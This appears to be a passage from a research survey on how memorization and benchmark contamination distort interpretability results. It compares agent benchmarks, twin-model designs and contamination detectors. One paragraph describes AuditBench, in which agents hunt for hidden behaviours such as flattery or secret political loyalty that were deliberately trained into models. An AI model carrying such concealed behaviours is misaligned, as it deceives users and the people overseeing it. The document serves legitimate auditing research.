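The sharp drop is also compatible with memorization. The agent was told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so when those results were noise, Claude may have described the noise even if it remembered the published role. The test rules out pure recitation but doesn't show how much memory helped Claude interpret good results. A more informative test would present one head's results under another head's number and check which role the agent reports.

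Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) got a clearer answer by shuffling a network's weights in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost perfect at reading a small network's raw weights and naming the game it played. When the team shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers must have depended on the weights.

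### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to grade an agent's groups without a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the team swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what information it passes on (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

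$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. They ran the swaps on 40 prompts per task.

In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

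| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Items in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groupings scored clearly higher than random ones, which suggests that the score measures something real. Groupings closer to the published ones also tended to score higher in every task except IOI on Pythia. But even the published groupings scored far below 1, and individual runs varied a lot. For acronyms, each system's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the published grouping's 0.16.

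The test covers only attention heads, and it scores the groups without checking their descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and be wrong about what they do. The test also doesn't stop an agent from using memorized findings. An agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, as high as the best run of either system. The test's main advantage is that researchers could use it on circuits nobody has analyzed, where there are no findings to recall. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

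Another option is to grade the experiments along with the conclusion. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns a project's code and checks whether the results support its claims. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, including ten in which AI agents replicated established papers, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This kind of check can catch a recited conclusion that has no evidence behind it, but it can't detect whether an agent that ran sound experiments already knew the results.

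### Benchmarks built from new models

Several 2026 benchmarks avoid published findings by building new models with known answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program determines each component's correct role. The researchers left out two IOI tasks because agents might have memorized the IOI circuit.

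The best scores, from different models, were 79 percent for classifying components into five types and 83 percent for describing the whole task. Always choosing the most common type would score 44 percent on the classification. The networks come from an earlier benchmark, *InterpBench* (2024), so some leakage is possible, although Khan and colleagues wrote the role descriptions themselves.

Guessing is still possible on this benchmark. On 31 of the tasks, the team compared their agent, which follows a fixed sequence of observation and testing, with Claude Code, a general coding agent. Both agents described 77 percent of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the model's internals in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

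Khan and colleagues also tested their agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. The paper describing that circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models running the agent. The agent explained 8 of the 10 components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is some evidence that an agent can explain a circuit in an ordinary language model without having memorized the answer, but it comes from only one circuit.

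Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) dealt with guessing more directly in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using randomly generated rules. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. It couldn't have memorized the rules, because they were generated for the experiment. Some agents also received the output of an interpretability tool, and the difference in accuracy shows what the tool added beyond what an agent could guess from the ten decisions. When models gave no explanation of their decisions, or a misleading one, gradient-based feature attribution added 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

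In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks for hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that the team trained into 56 models. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which samples many text completions and doesn't look inside the model. There is no published analysis of these models for the agent to recall. But it gets ten guesses per model, and flattery is a well-known problem in chatbots, so some successes may come more from general knowledge than from investigation.

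By contrast, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* to find features in the public Gemma 2 model, and compared their choices with expert ones from Neuronpedia, a public database. Turning off internet access kept agents from looking up the features but not from recalling them. But recall can't have supplied all the answers, because the expert features score 85.6 overall and the best agent averaged 65.8.

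*AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes problems that have no known answer. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, and it has not yet managed to understand one with 432. ARC grades an explanation by using it to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, then comparing that estimate with one made by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of compute. An agent could recall ARC's partial analysis of the 432-parameter model, but that wouldn't be enough to meet this standard.

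### The limits of new material

Success on a purpose-built model may not carry over to ordinary ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easy such a model is to interpret depends strongly on how researchers trained it, even when the resulting behavior is equally strong. In AuditBench, agents did better on models trained on documents describing the hidden behavior than on models trained on demonstrations of it. Released benchmarks can also leak into later training data, but with Zhong and colleagues' design, researchers can get around this by generating new rules and training new models.

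Unpublished research offers more realistic questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents couldn't have memorized the findings, which had never been public, but the method is expensive and hard to scale. Reviewing takes experts days, and the reviewers know that an AI wrote the paper and may favor their own approach. A question also can't be safely reused once the original paper is public, and one of the two papers came out soon after the experiments ended.

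## How should an interpretability study control for memorization?

To find out whether memorization affects an explanation, a researcher needs to compare items that were in the model's training data with otherwise similar items that were not. How well they can do this depends on their access to the training data. If the data is public, they can search it for each test item. If they can afford to train a model, they can randomly choose which items to include in its training data. Otherwise, they have to create new items or infer from the model's behavior which items it was trained on, and both options are less reliable.

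### Search the training data first

The training data of Pythia and the OLMo models is public, so the easiest first step is to search it for the evaluation data. Wei and colleagues built an index that quickly finds exact phrases, and used it to check that the texts they planted in Hubble weren't already in its web text. For texts of more than 40 tokens, they searched for overlapping pieces half the text's length, because a copy may be incomplete. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 percent of the total. Test questions are often so short that they match many documents by chance, so in those cases they dropped the question and kept the documents.

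A match shows that an item was exposed, but an item without a match may still have been seen. Spiesberger and colleagues found many duplicates in Olmo 3's data that share almost no wording with the test item. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) notes that reworded questions can get into training data by accident, for example when people discuss a benchmark online or when a developer trains on another model's output. A second search, in which a language model judges likely matches, takes more compute but is worth running at least on the items that the study will call unseen.

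Among interpretability studies, Lasy et al. and Dentan et al. took their recited passages from the Pile, and Haller et al. used OLMo's data. Biderman et al. also cite Huang et al. (2024), who used causal interventions to study verbatim memorization in controlled settings. But a corpus search can't make exposed and unseen items comparable. Text with many copies on the web tends to be famous or formulaic, so a difference found this way is a reason to run a better experiment.

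### Ways to get unseen items

Many researchers control for memorization by using items published after the model's training cutoff. This costs little if someone else has written the items, as with a new math competition, but writing them can be expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written questions, cost more than $120,000. New items also stop controlling for memorization in any later model that trains on them.

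Topic, style and difficulty can all change along with the date. WikiMIA, a benchmark for methods that detect training data, labeled Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as seen and later ones as unseen. Wei and colleagues report that other researchers could separate the two using date cues alone. A simple check is to train a classifier on the text of the old and new items, with no access to the model. If the classifier can tell them apart, a probe might too, regardless of what the model has memorized. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, make this check mandatory. Six of their comparisons failed it because the seen and unseen texts came from different sources.

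Rewriting old items keeps the topic and costs little, but it may not stop the model from recalling the answer, and it can change the question. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting on ten models and five benchmarks. Let $r_i(M, D)$ be 1 if model $M$ answers question $i$ of benchmark $D$ correctly and 0 if not. Let $D'$ be the rewritten benchmark and $M^*$ the model after fine-tuning on the original questions. Their two measures are

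$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|r_i(M, D) - r_i(M, D')\right|,$$

$$\text{resistance} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|r_i(M, D') - r_i(M^*, D')\right|.$$

Fidelity is high if rewriting a question doesn't change whether a clean model gets it right. Resistance is high if training on the original question doesn't change whether the model gets the rewritten one right. The table gives averages for MMLU after light contamination.

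| Version of the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Six kinds of rewriting combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New recall questions based on the old ones | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Contamination changed the result on 11.8 percent of the original questions. Combining six kinds of rewriting lowered this only to 9.9 percent, and the rewriting changed the clean model's result on 31 percent of questions. One rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. No rewriting method resisted contamination significantly better than the original questions on all five benchmarks. The contaminated models had also trained on 20,000 general instructions, so some of the changed results may not be due to memorization.

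A study that rewrites exposed items should rewrite some unseen items in the same way. If a circuit's faithfulness falls by 0.15 when exposed items are rewritten and by 0.10 when unseen ones are, only the extra 0.05 could come from exposure. For math problems, changing just the numbers is often better than rewording, because a program can compute the new answer and the memorized answer is now wrong. The new numbers should have as many digits as the old ones to keep the difficulty similar.

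Invented names and words suit tasks where everything the model needs is in the prompt. *MIB* has a private test set for its name-completion task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test names, but the names are still ordinary and the sentence pattern is familiar. Fully invented names solve part of that problem, but they usually split into more tokens, and rarer ones, which can change a circuit even if the mechanism stays the same. Models can also guess some invented facts. Hubble's fictional biographies pair names with plausible nationalities, and models that had never seen the biographies could sometimes guess the nationality from the name alone, so a random ID number is a better test of memorization.

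Random token sequences are easy to generate and almost certainly absent from the training data, so researchers use them to measure attention heads that copy. But these sequences lack grammar and meaning. A head that copies random tokens perfectly may have little effect in ordinary prose, where other parts of the model also predict the next word.

### Training on a synthetic task

The most complete way to rule out memorized test items is to generate all the training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on problems that resemble school math, which they produced with a generator called iGSM. A typical problem is to work out how many backpacks one school has, given how the numbers of studios and backpacks in several schools depend on each other.

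To keep the test problems separate from the training problems, they reduced each solution to a template by removing its numbers and names. They hashed each template to a number from 0 to 22, trained the models only on templates with numbers below 17, and tested them on the rest. The harder version has at least 90 trillion possible templates, far too many for a small model to memorize. The models solved about 99 percent of new problems of the kind they had trained on. They also solved most problems that needed 28 to 32 steps, although no training solution had more than 21.

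Ye and colleagues then trained probes for six properties, such as whether a quantity is needed for the answer. The probes were accurate before the model had written any of its solution, and did much better than the same probes on an untrained model. When the model calculated a quantity it didn't need, the probe had usually marked that quantity as needed too. It classified these quantities correctly only 17 to 49 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent or more for all quantities in the same kind of problem. This is good evidence that the probe detects information the model uses, because a probe that computed the answer from the text wouldn't share the model's errors.

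But almost everything else changes along with exposure. The models read one narrow type of English, and their arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. The study also has no memorized problems for comparison, so it shows what a mechanism can look like without memorization but not how memorization would change it. A follow-up could add that comparison by repeating some training problems hundreds of times.

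### Plant half of a test set

The strongest design uses two models that differ only in exposure:

1. Divide a test set at random into two halves.
2. Add one half to a model's training data.
3. Train a twin on the same data, in the same order and from the same starting weights, but without that half.
4. Check that the first model has memorized the planted items, since exposure often leaves no lasting memory.
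5. Find and test the explanation in both models, on both halves.

Suppose the explanation is a circuit, and its faithfulness is as follows.

| | Planted items | Other items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Twin | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The effect of exposure is

$$(0.92 - 0.80) - (0.84 - 0.81) = 0.12 - 0.03 = 0.09.$$

The twin saw neither half, so its difference of 0.03 must come from the items themselves, because random halves are never perfectly matched. Without the twin, a researcher would have reported 0.12 as the effect of memorization.

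The calculation assumes that planting one half of the items doesn't affect the other half. If the exposed model had scored 0.85 on the other items instead of 0.80, the estimate would fall to 0.04, even though faithfulness on the planted items would be just as high. That could happen if the planted items taught the model something about the whole benchmark, as in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. The study should therefore report all four numbers.

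The study should also report the logit differences behind its faithfulness scores, because faithfulness is a ratio and can stay the same when those differences change. For example, memorization might raise the full model's logit difference from 5.0 to 9.0 and the circuit's from 4.4 to 7.8, while the fully overwritten model stays at 1.0. Faithfulness would be 0.85 both before and after, even though the circuit favors the right answer much more strongly after memorization.

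Researchers should group near-duplicates and other related items before splitting an evaluation set, then randomly assign whole groups to be included in the training data or left out. Wei and colleagues split ELLie, a test of how models understand sentences that leave words out. Many of its items share a first sentence, and random assignment put some of these in the training data and left out others. Models trained on the included items then got more than half of the left-out items right, while models trained without ELLie got almost none right. The team concluded that ELLie couldn't be used to study how more training data dilutes memorization.

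### Using Hubble, or training a new pair

With Hubble, researchers can use this design without training anything. It has four main pairs of models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. Each pair has a standard model and one whose training data includes the planted texts. Wei and colleagues chose at random how many times each text appears, so researchers can check whether an effect grows with repetition. They aimed for more than 1,000 items per dataset in the groups with zero copies and one copy. They also released intermediate training checkpoints and designed the output layer to work with the logit lens.

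Hubble's developers suggest using the models for interpretability, but no published study appears to have compared circuits or probes between the twins. The choice of task matters for such a comparison. On MMLU, only the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scores well above chance, at 54 percent. The others score 25 to 28 percent, about the same as guessing, so they have no mechanism for answering unseen questions that could be compared with recall. Hubble also covers only pretraining, and leaks in later stages probably matter more.

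Training a new pair of models takes a lot of compute. On 100 billion tokens, a Hubble model with 1 billion parameters took 1,130 GPU-hours to train, and one with 8 billion parameters took 7,620. Continuing to train an existing model takes much less. Shihab and colleagues trained Pythia-160M for 400 more steps, with four copies each of 200 SQuAD questions, and held out 200 others. However, exposure at the end of training leaves a stronger memory than the same exposure earlier.

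They also repeated the experiment with five random seeds, each with its own clean twin. For each seed $s$, they calculated

$$D_s = \text{gap}_s(\text{contaminated}) - \text{gap}_s(\text{clean}),$$

where the gap is the difference in a detection score between exposed and held-out items. Exact copies had the largest effect, followed by paraphrases and then by questions with shuffled words. Planting only the answers also seemed to have an effect at first, but this turned out to be drift in the baseline.

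Repeated pairs also show how small an effect the study could have detected. With $n$ pairs whose effects have standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest effect that a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

$$(t_{0.975} + t_{0.80})\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the $t$ values come from the $t$ distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. If $\sigma$ is 0.04, this is 0.07 for five pairs and 0.12 for three. So the effect of 0.09 in the example would probably show up with five pairs, but a study with three could easily miss it. Hubble has only one pair for each combination of model size and training length, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs.

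### Compare the explanations fairly

Whatever the source of the unseen items, the comparison itself needs several controls:

1. Find the explanation on one part of each group and test it on another, so that a close fit to particular items doesn't look like a real effect. *MIB* provides separate splits for this. The cost is a smaller sample for each step.
2. Use the same settings for both groups, since different settings can produce different circuits. This costs nothing.
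3. Repeat the search on new samples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a very different circuit. Three samples for each of two groups in two models means 12 searches instead of 4.
4. Test a circuit from an unrelated task on the same items. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks look much alike across tasks, because they contain mostly the same MLP blocks. If the unrelated circuit does equally well, good results on both groups mean little. This takes one more search.
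5. If the method adds noise, record how much damage the noise does to each group. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that models recover less well from noise on memorized passages than on others. Restoring an activation could therefore have a larger effect on memorized items simply because there is more damage to repair. The researcher already has these numbers.
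6. For a probe, subtract the separability null, which requires a second set of altered texts and a second probe.

### When the training data is secret

Anyone can inspect the activations of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but their developers don't release the training data. With fully closed models, researchers may see only text. In both cases, they have to rely on the model's behavior for evidence that it was trained on the evaluation data.

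A simple test is to have the model complete a truncated question, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the missing part is long and hard to predict, an exact completion is strong evidence that the model has memorized the question, but not that it has memorized the answer or would use it. To check whether a model could predict the missing text without having seen it, the researcher can give the same prompts to a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out.

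A model's failure to complete a benchmark item is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that item. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for a model that researchers deliberately contaminated and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The completion test had an average AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing. A method that compares the model with a reference model reached 0.88, but it requires a suitable reference model.

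Another test works on multiple-choice questions and needs only text output. The researcher hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), commercial models often produced the exact missing option. A model usually can't work out the hidden option from the rest of the question, so an exact match suggests memorization unless the options follow a pattern such as 10, 20, 30.

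*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDeC, a test for contamination that needs the model's token probabilities. CoDeC measures how well the model predicts each item with and without another item from the same dataset placed before it as an example. The example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt recall. The score is the share of items that the model predicts less well with the example, and Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80 percent as a warning sign. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

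In the CoDeC paper's tests, the method almost perfectly separated datasets the models had trained on from datasets they hadn't, with an AUROC of 0.999. But the two groups also differed in kind, since many of the unseen datasets were recent benchmarks or news. When a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. CoDeC can therefore suggest that a model knows a benchmark or something like it, but it can't tell which questions the model has seen.

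In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) show how much detectors disagree. In one test, they applied three detectors to the training and test splits of four parts of the Pile, using Pythia models of four sizes. Pythia was trained only on the training splits, so the right answer was always known. The table shows how many of the eight results for each part were correct.

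| Method | Common Crawl | Europarl | Hacker News | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| CoDeC | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

CoDeC flagged every split as training data, including all the test splits. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates its own unseen text for comparison, mistook the Hacker News training data for unseen text and the test data for training data. LLM Dataset Inference did best, but it needs a set of similar items that the model definitely hasn't seen, and a researcher who had those could use them directly in the study. Across 25 models and all their tests, Zarzecki and colleagues found that 201 of 335 results were correct. They conclude that records of what went into the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

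A negative result may also just mean that the detector was too weak. In the largest Hubble model, standard detectors could barely separate MMLU questions planted once from unseen ones (AUROC 0.52 to 0.58), but did so almost perfectly for questions planted 256 times. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest share of exposed items that a test on $m$ items can detect:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

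Here $e$ is the difference in average score between exposed and clean items, divided by the standard deviation for clean items. With $e = 0.5$ and 1,000 items, at least 16 percent of the benchmark would have to be exposed. Near-duplicates don't count as separate items. The formula often fails when it gives a small sample size, so Shihab and colleagues advise simulating the actual test instead.

### What to report

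A study that explains a model using a public benchmark should report:

- Exposure status: how many items are exposed, unseen or unknown, and how the researchers decided. For a detector, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends also stating what access it needed, what data calibrated it, how often it gives false alarms, and how long before the training cutoff the benchmark came out.
- Results before and after filtering for correct answers, with the number of items removed from each group, because the filter can raise the share of memorized items.
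- Results for exposed and unseen items separately, with raw values as well as ratios. If exposure is unknown, results for items the model can and can't complete are a weak substitute.
- Transfer between groups: how well the explanation found on exposed items works on unseen ones, and the reverse, with circuits of equal size.
- Repeated runs: how much the result varies between samples, search seeds and, where possible, trained models.
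- The smallest effect the study could have detected. "We found no effect of exposure, and would probably have detected a difference in faithfulness of 0.07 or more" tells readers much more than "we found no effect."
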